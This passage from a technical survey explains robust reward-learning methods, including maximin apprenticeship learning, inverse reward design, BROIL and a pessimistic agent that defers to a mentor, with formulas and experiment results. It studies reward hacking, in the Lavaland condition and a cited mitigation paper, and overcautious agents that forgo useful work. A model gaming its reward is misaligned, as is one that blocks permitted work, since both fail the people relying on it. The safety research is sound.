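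A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can list it twice, once as it is and once negated. But if the designer does this for every feature, any plan whose totals differ from the expert's does worse than the expert on at least one listed feature. The value of the game then drops to 0, and the machine can only mimic the expert. The 2015 maximin proposal had the same problem when its list contained every function and its opposite, except that its machine did nothing.

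Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. They gave the learner features that marked speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. One expert drove at top speed and did not care about collisions, while another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
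| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game-playing learner, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game-playing learner, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game-playing learner, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

For the last row, Syed and Schapire set the expert's totals to zero, which turns the rule into plain maximin. The resulting car went as fast as it could without risking a collision. The car that learned from the fast expert crashed every two seconds, so here a demonstration made the driving more dangerous than no demonstration. The adversary could put all the weight on speed, which forced the learner to match an expert who never slowed down. For the same reason, v\* was 0 in that test, and the theorem did not guarantee the halving of the collision rate.

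The learner here uses the expert's behaviour only as a baseline and infers nothing from it about what she wants. The adversary can choose weights under which her behaviour is absurd. For example, if a driver rams other cars at every opportunity, the adversary can still put all the weight on avoiding collisions, though the driver presumably doesn't.

### Keeping only the rewards that fit

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, treat the demonstrations as evidence. They assume that the expert is good but not necessarily perfect, and keep the weights under which her policy comes within ε of the best possible one:

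w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(π) − ε for every policy π.

The weights may be negative, but each must lie between −1 and 1. The learner then maximises its lowest return over all the weights consistent with the demonstrations. It no longer compares its performance with the expert's, so it can work in a different environment from hers if the two share the same features. Several experts can contribute, each in her own environment, and the learner keeps only the weights that fit all of them. This pools evidence about one set of preferences rather than finding a compromise between people who want different things.

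Huang and colleagues use two routes to illustrate how maximin differs from apprenticeship learning. The expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. Apprenticeship learning stays with the top route because the bottom one falls 10 short of the expert under the first function. If ε is 25, both functions are consistent with her choice, and maximin takes the bottom route because it guarantees 90 instead of 70.

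That choice looks sensible, but maximin also makes it when ε is much smaller. Suppose that any weighted average of the two functions is possible and that ε is 1. The demonstration now rules out every average under which the top route is worth less than 89. Maximin still prefers the bottom route because its guarantee is better by 1, although the owner loses 10 if the expert's route was worth 100. Under minimax regret, a machine that can't randomise would stay on the top route, where the largest regret is 1. So a maximin learner may depart from a nearly perfect expert's route to improve its guarantee only slightly.

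The designer also has to choose ε, which is in effect a model of how competent the expert is. If the expert is worse than ε allows, the set excludes her true preferences and the guarantee no longer applies to her. A large enough ε keeps them in the set, but it also admits many other preferences that the machine then has to guard against.

### Reducing the problem to ordinary planning

The consistent set has infinitely many constraints, one for each policy that might beat the expert, so Huang and colleagues never list them all. To test some weights w, they plan as if w were the true weights. If the resulting policy beats the expert by more than ε, they reject w, along with all other weights under which that same policy beats her by more than ε. They also solve a series of planning problems to test whether any policy can achieve a proposed list of feature totals. The ellipsoid method, a standard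 way to optimise over a set using only such tests, then finds the exact maximin policy in polynomial time, provided that ordinary planning takes polynomial time.

The exact method is slow in practice because each query triggers many more, so Huang and colleagues also give an approximate method called follow-the-perturbed-leader. In each round, the learner adds up all the adversary's past weights, adds random noise, and plans for the total. The adversary adds up the learner's past feature totals, also with noise, and picks the consistent weights that give this sum the lowest score. The output is a random choice among the learner's policies. Multiplicative weights would not work here because the adversary's basic options are now the corners of the consistent set instead of k single features, and there may be exponentially many corners.

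After T rounds, the approximate policy's guarantee is within

k² · (6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T

of the best achievable, with probability at least 1 − 2ξ. This is a loose bound. With 5 features and 5,000 rounds, it allows an error of about 4.6 at 90% confidence, even though no weight exceeds 1. The method seems to converge much faster than that. On a grid of 50 by 50 squares with 25 features, it appeared to settle after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

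In the main experiment, an expert crossed a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal with a reward of 10. The grid had four types of terrain, each with a penalty of up to 0.5 per square. The maximin learner then crossed a 50-by-50 grid in which a fifth of the squares had a type of terrain the expert had never encountered. It avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise favoured the same types as the expert. A comparison policy that assigned the new terrain a random penalty often walked across it. When every move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, the maximin learner kept further away from unknown squares, though it sometimes slipped onto one.

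This is what maximin should do, since the demonstrations do not rule out the lowest reward the set allows for the new terrain. It would be just as cautious about new terrain that was harmless, such as a lawn. Huang and colleagues do not report how much longer the safe routes were, and they used only maps on which the goal remained worth reaching under every reward function consistent with the demonstrations.

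Their other experiment shows more clearly how much reward a cautious learner can give up. A cart has to balance a pole and receives a reward of 1 for every step it survives. One zone of the track, marked by a blue block, subtracts 2 per step, and another, marked by a yellow block, adds 2. One expert had practised with only the blue block and another with only the yellow one. After watching just the blue-block expert, the learner stayed in a narrow strip between the two zones, so it missed the yellow zone, where the reward per step was three times that on plain track. When it was also given the yellow-block expert's policy, it moved into that zone, because the second demonstration had ruled out a bad possibility, much as the owner's answer did in the garden example.

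### Why maximin over rewards is tractable

Both methods work because return is linear in the rewards, as in Regan and Boutilier's formula, and also in the frequencies of the policy's actions. The learner and the adversary therefore play a game in which each has a convex set of options and the payoff is linear in each player's choice. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of introductory notes on worst-case planning, shows that if the reward set is convex, closed and bounded, some maximin policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state.

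Minimax regret over the same set is NP-hard, because the adversary's payoff then includes the value of the best policy for each reward function, which is not linear in the reward. Uncertainty about how the world responds to actions is difficult because how often a fixed policy visits each state then depends on the model, and the usual methods work only if the adversary picks the model for each state separately. Planning with uncertain rewards does not require a similar assumption, which would seldom hold because a person's preferences in different states are usually related.

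A maximin policy may have to randomise, however. Suppose that one of two actions pays 1 at every step and the other pays nothing, and the machine doesn't know which is which. If it takes the left-hand action with probability x each time, its worst expected return is

min(x, 1 − x) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, an even chance guarantees 5, while always taking the same action guarantees 0.

How the machine randomises matters to the owner. If it tosses a fresh coin at every step, its total will usually be within about 1 of the expected 5. Syed and Schapire's learner, like that of Huang and colleagues, draws one policy at the start and keeps to it, so here she gets either 10 or nothing. Both methods have the same expected return, which is all the theorems cover. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one policy in the mixture must satisfy their guarantee by itself, but the learner can't tell which,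 because that depends on the true weights. It is better to replace the mixture with a stationary policy that has the same action frequencies. Grand-Clément's results imply that one always exists when only the rewards are uncertain.

The result about stationary policies also assumes that the reward set has no gaps. If the two extreme reward functions are the only possibilities and the machine can see its reward, it should try one action at random, then use the reward to identify the better action and take that one from then on. This guarantees 9.5. If every average of the two functions is also possible, the guarantee falls back to 5, because both actions might give a reward of 0.5 and neither would be better. In an assistance game the machine does not see the reward, so it would have to learn from the person's reactions.

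### Rewards without limits

All these results depend on a limit to how large the rewards can be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, construct an example without such a limit, in which a learner has to apply an expert's preferences in a new environment. They measure the worst case by regret, and every policy's largest regret is infinite, so the rule can't rank the policies.

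A version of the problem arises if the machine has watched the owner choose watering over raking in a garden with only beds, and then moves to a garden that also has a greenhouse. A day's work in the greenhouse may be worth k to her and work on the beds nothing, or a day's watering may be worth k and greenhouse work nothing. Her behaviour fits both cases. If the machine spends a fraction x of its time watering and the rest in the greenhouse, its daily regret is xk in the first case and (1 − x)k in the second. The larger of these is at least k/2, so if k has no limit, the worst-case regret is infinite for every x.

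Plain maximin fails even more easily. Under a reward function that gives −k for every action in every state, all policies return −k/(1 − γ), so they are equally good and no demonstration can rule the function out. Limiting each reward to between −1 and 1 does not help, because a reward of −1 everywhere still gives every policy the lowest possible return, so all policies have the same worst case. The learner needs something that distinguishes between policies. In Syed and Schapire's game, this is the comparison with the expert, since a constant reward adds the same amount to the expert's value and the learner's. In the gridworld, the fixed reward for reaching the goal serves the same purpose.

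The regret rule requires only that rewards be limited, but its choice depends on the shape of the limits. If both jobs have the same maximum reward, the machine divides its time equally between the beds and the greenhouse, whatever that maximum is. But suppose the designer lets a day of watering be worth anything from 0 to 1, and a day in the greenhouse, about which she knows less, anything from 0 to 10. If the machine spends a share x of its time on the beds, its largest regrets are 10x and 1 − x, and it minimizes the larger of the two by spending ten days out of eleven in the greenhouse. Nothing the owner did suggests that the owner would want this. Lazzati and Metelli make the same complaint more generally, arguing that a learner that confines rewards to the range from −1 to 1 introduces a bias that nobody has worked out.

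### Planning for the average instead

Their alternative is to minimise the average regret over a bounded part of the consistent set. Because return is linear in the reward, this amounts to planning for the average of the reward functions in that part, which they call the centroid. The learner therefore solves a single planning problem, without an adversary.

Averaging over reward functions requires weights, and equal weights can favor some policies over others. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two states, two actions and therefore four deterministic policies. If every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely, one of these policies is optimal with a probability of only 1/6 when future rewards count almost as much as present ones. The learner would therefore start out treating some demonstrations as more likely than others. Lazzati and Metelli correct this by limiting the values that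 a reward function gives to states and actions, rather than the rewards themselves. Each deterministic policy is then optimal for an equal share of the reward functions in the set.

The centroid has a simple formula. If the expert is optimal, her action in a state she visited gets a reward of 1 and every other action there gets 0. If she chooses at random but favors better actions, one version of the formula gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of her probability of taking it. An optimal expert's centroid is exact once the data include every state on her path. If there are 20 such states and each appears in at least half of her demonstrations, 12 sufficiently long demonstrations are enough with 95% probability.

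The formula also has a weakness, because it rewards the expert's actions and not what they achieved. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on 10-by-10 grids where the new environment reversed the controls, so that the action for "right" moved the learner left. The learner tried to replay the expert's actions in the states where she had taken them. An expert who had pressed "right" to reach the right-hand side would now want the learner to press "left". Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier researchers found that the logarithmic version of this reward can lead to errors in new environments. They defend the reward on the grounds that it minimises average error when the learner has no other information.

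Whether this brings back a prior depends on one's objection to the prior. Lazzati and Metelli's learner chooses exactly the policy that a Bayesian with their distribution as a prior would choose. They describe the distribution as a mathematical tool and say they do not assume the expert's reward was drawn from it, but this makes no difference to the person the learner works for. The distribution also changes with the environment in which she gave the demonstration, although her preferences do not. It treats policies evenly in that environment but may not do so in the new one.

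A worst-case learner also acts as if it had a prior, the least favourable one, so choosing between the two rules means choosing between two artificial priors. They differ most in how they treat situations the expert never encountered. Huang and colleagues' learner went around the unknown terrain. In Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm for an optimal expert, every action in an unvisited state gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions, which was 0.2 on their grids. In a state the expert visited, copying the expert gets 1 and any other action gets 0. When it can't copy the expert, such a learner therefore prefers entering an unvisited state to trying a different action in a visited one.

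## Inverse reward design and BROIL: keeping a posterior but planning for its bad cases

People who program a robot usually write a reward function rather than demonstrate the task. They try the function in the situations they have thought of and correct it until the robot behaves well there. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the finished function as evidence about what the designer wants, much as other methods treat a demonstration. This evidence is reliable mainly in situations like the ones the designer tested. Unlike Huang and colleagues' learner, the paper's robot starts from a prior over reward functions and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then plans for the bad cases in its posterior instead of the average.

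"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later comes to lava, which she never considered. If it maximises her reward function as written, it may drive straight in. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her test maps, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she thinks lava is harmless.

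### What a written reward is evidence of

Suppose a route ξ has feature totals φ(ξ), such as the number of squares of grass and of dirt it crosses, and its reward is w · φ(ξ). Write w\* for the weights the designer has in mind, w̃ for the weights she writes down, and M̃ for the environment she tests them in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she chooses w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w\* · φ̃(w̃)),

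where φ̃(w̃) lists the feature totals that the robot would collect on average in M̃ if it planned with w̃. This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to the choice of a reward function, and β now measures how good she is at designing one.

To compare hypotheses about w\*, the robot has to turn this proportionality into a probability. It divides by Z(w\*), the sum (or integral) of exp(β · w\* · φ̃(w′)) over every function w′ that she could have written. Suppose there are only two such functions, p and q, and she wrote p. Under the first hypothesis about what she wants, both functions lead to behaviour worth 10 to her. Under the second, p leads to behaviour worth 5 and q to behaviour worth 0. With β at 1, the probability that she would write p is 0.5 under the first hypothesis, since she would be just as likely to write q, and 0.993 under the second. Her choice therefore favours the second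 hypothesis by almost two to one. Without the division, the robot would favour the first, because 10 is more than 5.

Z is hard to compute because it has a term for every reward function she could have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. One approximation replaces the full set with a random sample. In the other, the robot plans with w̃ in M̃, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if it had watched β demonstrations with the resulting feature totals. A larger β means the robot assumes she is better at reward design.

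No route on Alice's maps crosses lava, so the lava total is 0 whatever function she writes, and lava's weight drops out of both the likelihood and Z. If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading her function doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava, so its caution comes from the prior. If the prior allowed lava only weights between 0 and 1, the robot would have no reason to treat lava as dangerous, however cautiously it planned.

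The inference also assumes that Alice wrote her function with the test maps in mind and did not know where the robot would end up. A more general model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly assumes that, given the true reward, the written reward is independent of the environment.

### Choosing a route from a sample of rewards

Planning for the posterior average would throw away the robot's uncertainty, since it amounts to planning with the mean reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights w₁, …, wₙ from the posterior and have the robot take the route whose worst reward across the sample is highest:

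max over ξ of min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ).

As with the 2015 maximin proposal, the choice depends on where each reward function has its zero. Suppose route A is worth 5 under one sampled reward function and 3 under another, while route B is worth 2 and 4. The robot takes A, whose worst reward is 3. If the designer instead measures every feature relative to B, A is worth 3 and −1 and B is worth 0 under both, so the robot takes B. If she measures the features relative to A, the robot takes A. The robot chooses the reference option unless another one is better under every sampled reward function.

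The designer therefore has to choose reference features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- With the *starting state* as the reference, a robot that is very unsure tends to stay where it is.
- With the *average feature totals from training*, it falls back on routes like those it took in the tests.
- With a *measure of all the reward available* under each set of weights, it favours routes that compare well with the alternatives.

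The training totals worked best. The researchers think this is because the new maps were so similar to the old ones that a familiar kind of route was usually available. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

The robot can also take the minimum at each step instead of over the whole route. Suppose a short cut crosses one square of moss and one of shale, both new to the robot. Under one sampled reward function, moss is worth −10 and shale 2, and under the other these values are reversed. A detour over familiar ground is worth −12 under both. The short cut is worth −8 under either function, so a robot that takes the minimum over whole routes chooses the short cut. A robot that takes the minimum at each step scores the short cut at −20 and takes the detour, although neither reward function scores the short cut that low. The step-by-step rule is easier to compute, because it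 gives every square a fixed score and so leaves the robot with an ordinary planning problem.

In a preliminary comparison, taking the minimum at each step was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this approach makes up for an imprecise posterior. For example, suppose moss and shale are each harmful with probability 0.1, independently, and the robot draws 20 samples. There is a 77% chance that each is harmful in at least one sample, but only an 18% chance that both are harmful in the same sample. A robot that needs a single sampled reward function to cover every danger will therefore often not have one.

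### Lavaland

The main experiment took place in Lavaland, a grid with four types of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In two proof-of-concept conditions, the robot had direct indicators of terrain type. In two harder conditions, terrain type was latent, so the robot could only observe features that varied with it.

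| Condition | What the robot can sense | What happens at lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each type, including lava | Training gave no evidence about lava's weight |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each indicating grass, dirt or target | One sensor indicates grass, the other target |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square | A reward fitted to the other three types gives an arbitrary value |
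| Classifier features | The output of a classifier trained on three types | The classifier puts lava into one of the three |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often a robot entered lava, but they report the rates only as bar charts, without exact numbers. In both proof-of-concept conditions, a robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The results were much the same with raw observations, even though nobody had told the robot that lava existed. Many sets of weights fit grass, dirt and the target equally well but assign different rewards to lava, and this variation was enough to keep the robot away from it. Both kinds of robot did worse with classifier features because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which hid the differences the robot needed to detect.

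These tests show that the method avoids a hazard the designer forgot, but they give little evidence of how much reward the robot loses by being cautious, since a robot that never left its starting square would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava, and they suggest that it ask the designer more questions. The experiment also had no human designers. In the proof-of-concept conditions, the researchers drew the written reward at random.

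### How many samples to draw

A robot that plans for the worst of n samples becomes more cautious as n grows. In the desk example, the robot gives the papers a 0.1 probability of mattering, and it bins them whenever they are rubbish in every sample. This happens 59% of the time with 5 samples, 35% with 10 and 0.5% with 50. The number of samples therefore affects how much risk the robot takes with somebody's papers, as well as how much computing time it needs.

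Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, use a more flexible rule in which the machine draws N reward functions and plans for the k worst. The rule is close to maximin when k is 1 and N is large, and it plans for the average when k equals N. If k and N grow in proportion, the rule approaches CVaR over the worst k/N of cases, so extra samples make the answer more precise without making it more cautious.

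They tested the rule on a program that had learned to label handwritten digits. A correct label earned 1, a wrong label earned 0, and an eleventh action, asking for help, always earned 0.25. The sampled reward functions were separately trained neural networks whose outputs matched on digits but could differ on anything else. A policy based on a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time when shown pictures of clothing.

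With k at 1 and N at 20, the program asked for help with 29% of the clothing pictures when it chose the worst network for the whole collection, and with 89% when it chose the worst network for each picture separately. This is the same distinction as between a whole route and a single step. On ordinary digits, where the evidence was good, the program asked for help no more than 2% of the time. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) extends the rule to machines that may never observe the reward in a new situation, as is normal in an assistance game.

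### Mixing the average with the bad cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the designer set the degree of caution directly. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)].

Here R is a reward function drawn from the posterior, ψ measures how well policy π does under it, and λ is between 0 and 1. CVaR_α is the average over the worst 1 − α of cases, so α = 0.95 means the worst 5%. The machine maximises the average when λ is 1 and considers only the bad cases when λ is 0. Brown and colleagues argue that a self-driving car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but that a vacuum cleaner can be less careful with an unfamiliar floor pattern.

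In the desk example, suppose the machine counts the worst 10% of cases. It leaves the papers alone if λ is below 0.22, boxes them if λ is between 0.22 and 0.84, and bins them if λ is higher.

Giving hypotheses probabilities also makes it harder for a single hypothesis to veto action. Under plain maximin, the possibility that the owner likes the garden untended (v4) was enough to stop all work. Suppose the machine gives that possibility a probability of 0.01 and the other three 0.33 each. Over the worst 10% of cases, clearing and replanting averages −1.1, watering and pruning 0.85, and inaction 0, so the machine waters and prunes even with λ at 0. It would go back to doing nothing only if it averaged over less than the worst 1.5% of cases.

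To find the best policy efficiently, Brown and colleagues write CVaR as

CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(σ − X, 0)] / (1 − α) ).

For boxing the papers, X is 4 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Over the worst 20% of cases, the best σ is 4. The expected shortfall below 4 is 0.1 · 5 = 0.5, and dividing it by 0.2 gives 2.5. The result is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, the same as we found earlier by averaging the bad cases directly.

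This form turns the problem into a linear program. Its main unknowns are σ and, as in Regan and Boutilier's method, how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each sampled reward function adds one variable for how far the policy falls short of σ under that function, and constraints keep the frequencies consistent with the environment's transition probabilities. The program can be solved in polynomial time. On a grid of 3,600 squares, this took an average of 119 seconds on a laptop. That time excludes sampling the posterior, which usually requires solving a planning problem for every sample.

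The sampled CVaR is only an estimate. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a similar estimate while an agent learns about its environment, notes that using more samples reduces the bias but takes more computation and can make the agent explore too little.

### Two small tests of BROIL

The first test of BROIL used a prior and no demonstrations. A factory had to decide when to replace worn machine parts. Replacement had a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing was cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for old machines. Brown and colleagues modelled four stages of ageing, drew 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.99, so CVaR depended on the worst 20 of them. With λ at 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ at 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Intermediate values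 of λ greatly improved performance in the bad cases and reduced average performance only slightly.

In the second test, a robot watched someone cross a grid of red and white squares while keeping to the white ones. It then had to find its own way from a corner where it had seen no demonstration and where the shortest route crossed red. When it planned for the average, it took the shortest route. When it planned cautiously, with λ at 0, its route depended on whether ψ used the demonstrator's return as a baseline, even though the robot had a posterior. When ψ was the return minus the demonstrator's return, the robot avoided red completely. When ψ was the return alone, it crossed one red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and a long detour would cross many of them.

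BROIL did better than two older methods, one of them a linear-programming version of Syed and Schapire's game, both on average and in the worst 5% of cases. But Brown and colleagues judged all the policies by the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, which favoured BROIL. They also let the adversary in the game choose weights of either sign, because they did not want to assume that the robot knew which features were good. As in the garden where every feature appeared twice, this reduced the game to matching the demonstrator's feature totals.

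### Continuous problems

The linear program needs a finite list of states and a known model of how actions change them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their version, PG-BROIL, improves a policy by trial and error:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the recorded runs under each sampled reward function.
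3. Find σ, which separates the reward functions under which the policy is doing badly from the rest.
4. Adjust the policy to improve its scores, giving extra weight to the reward functions under which it is doing badly.

The second step takes more computation but no further runs in the environment. The fourth step gives each reward function a weight of λ, and adds (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if the policy is doing badly under it. At λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, the reward functions under which the policy is doing badly get a weight of 4.8, and the rest get 0.8. At λ = 0, the weights are 20 and 0, so the policy learns only from the few reward functions under which it does worst, and these can change from one round to the next. Javed and colleagues found that training could become unstable near λ = 0. In one navigation task, the policy trained at λ = 0 did worse than the one trained at λ = 0.2, both on average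 and in the bad cases.

In another task, a robot had to learn to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border, from only three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces on average and spent 0.1 steps in the border. A robot that used the same kind of posterior but planned for the mean collected 1.6 pieces and spent 1.2 steps there. The mean reward function gave about as much reward for being in the white area as for picking up rubbish, so a robot could score well under it while collecting little. Many of the sampled functions gave the white area a negative value, and PG-BROIL had to do well under those too, so it could not rely on staying there.

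On the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while none of the five competing methods averaged more than 1.7. However, Javed and colleagues report the rubbish and boxing results for the best λ in each, 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. A designer who does not know the true reward cannot check which λ earns the most of it.

### Asking again

A robot can also become less cautious by asking the designer about the reward. In active inverse reward design, introduced by Mindermann and colleagues in 2019, the robot repeatedly offers her several reward functions and asks which leads to the best behaviour in a test environment. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) uses a batch of environments for each query, has her answer separately for each environment, and adds a cautious planner for use until the robot has learned what she wants.

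On 12-by-12 grids, this version found the true reward after six queries (30 answers) with five environments per batch, and after one query (10 answers) with ten. The original method, which chose its queries in the same way, came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 queries but never found the reward exactly, because a single environment did not bring out every feature. When Liampas introduced new features with each batch, the new version needed about 40 answers. A program that knew the true reward gave all of these answers, and a person would find it harder to compare reward functions.

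The cautious planner was less successful. While the robot was unsure, it took more predictable routes but earned much less reward, and this gap closed only once an ordinary planner was also optimal. Liampas calls this problem "blindness to success", where the robot stayed in squares near the start that it was sure about and neglected its goal.

Of the four planners Liampas compared, the best subtracted the variance of the sampled rewards from their average. Another did the same with a penalty a hundred times larger, and the other two used the worst of 10 or of 100 samples. Penalising variance has a serious flaw, though, because it penalises rewards above the average as well as those below it. Suppose one action is certain to lose 1, and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 30. The second has an average of 15 and a variance of 225, so it scores −210 against the first action's −1, and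 the robot chooses the certain loss. Neither maximin nor CVaR would do this. Liampas warns that, with a large enough penalty, a robot might prefer an action it is certain will do harm.

### Better posteriors

All of these planners depend on the posterior, which older methods could compute properly only for small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster approximation, QVIRL, that can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. It estimates the long-term value of each action and works out the rewards from those values, so it doesn't have to solve a new planning problem for every candidate reward.

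They compared average and cautious planning on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five short demonstrations on each. They included a slow sampling method, which served as the reference posterior, and AVRIL, an earlier fast approximation. In the results below, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. The last two columns show every policy evaluated under the reference posterior, so values there can exceed 100.

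| Posterior and planning rule | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Reference, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

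With the reference posterior, planning for CVaR made little difference. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by 17 points and improved the bad cases by less than one, a gain well within the margin of error. It helped a great deal only with AVRIL, where it turned a policy that was worse than random into a mediocre one. AVRIL was also badly overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true reward in only 52% of states. This suggests that planning for CVaR may be most valuable as protection against a poor posterior, though improving the posterior helped far more.

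As the bottom row shows, a cautious machine would reject the policy that was best for the expert, because that policy averaged −4.1 over the worst 10% of the posterior, against 62.1 for the cautious policy. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the best policy did nothing to avoid the rest.

### Preferences that the posterior leaves out

BROIL's objective is equivalent to maximin over a credal set built around the posterior. The set contains every distribution that gives each reward function between λ and λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) times its posterior probability. With λ at 0.5 and α at 0.9, the upper limit is 5.5 times. As with plain CVaR, a reward function with zero posterior probability gets no protection for any λ and α. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values. If rewards have to be linear in those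 values, probably none of the reward functions the robot considers comes close to what the designer wants.

Sampling can also leave out preferences that the posterior allows. If the owner's true preference has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 reward functions will miss it 82% of the time. Missing it may be acceptable when the resulting harm is small, but the preferences that most need protection may be rare ones with high stakes.

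*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) returns to an uncertainty set. It trains a policy against all plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so a reward function does not need a high probability to be included. The designer must still decide how much correlation is sufficient, just as the designer had to choose ε in Huang and colleagues' work.

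## Pessimism over world models: deferring to a mentor, and infra-Bayesianism

Most of the methods so far assume that the machine knows how its actions change the world and is unsure only about the reward. But a gardening machine may be just as unsure what a new spray will do to the pond. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) treats both kinds of uncertainty together. Its agent considers many world-models, each of which takes the whole history and the agent's next action and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.

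The agent sees a reward at every step, perhaps a number that a person types in after judging its work, so this is not an assistance game. But her preferences are still uncertain in a similar way, because two world-models can predict the same effect of the spray on the pond and different scores for the result.

### An agent that plans for the worst probable model

The agent starts with a prior over world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total posterior probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. Later rewards count for less, and values run from 0 to 1.

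Suppose the gardening machine has four models and can either water the beds or use the spray.

| Model | Posterior | Value of spraying | Value of watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray works well | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Spray works fairly well | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Spray harms the pond | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Spray ruins the garden | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.85, the machine keeps the first two models and sprays, because spraying is worth at least 0.8 under both. If β is 0.95, it also keeps the third and waters the beds. It ignores the fourth unless β is at least 0.98. CVaR selects cases from the worst upwards, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent drops the least probable models, however bad they are, and doesn't weight the rest by probability.

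Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. When the agent defers, the mentor chooses the action, whereas the owner in the off-switch game could only approve or veto one. To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, then calculates the value of acting like that mentor in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own guaranteed value by more than a random positive margin, or if its guaranteed value is 0.

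For example, the machine with β at 0.95 can guarantee 0.5 by watering. It might draw a mentor who prunes the trees and a world in which pruning is worth 0.7. It then defers if the margin is below 0.2, the difference between the two values. If the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the machine defers on that draw with probability 0.1.

### The safety theorem

Cohen and Hutter's first main result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event E, such as spray reaching the pond. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent will never be the one to cause E for the first time, where

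δ = (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model μ. The constant c_E is the prior probability of a modified copy of μ, divided by w(μ). The copy matches μ until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever.

The proof depends on this copy. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour either. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the copy in its set, and any action that would cause E has a guaranteed value of 0. The agent therefore chooses an action with a positive guarantee, or defers to the mentor if there is none. In the garden, a far-fetched utility function could block all useful work. Cohen and Hutter deliberately use this kind of block, and the mentor can lift it. If the mentor sprays near the pond and the rewards stay above 0, the doctored copy is refuted and the machine may spray there too.

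The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it. However, the theorem needs several assumptions:

- The true world-model is among those the agent considers.
- The agent also considers a doctored copy for E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and by requiring E to be easy enough to detect within those limits.
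- The real rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount, although the agent thinks they might.

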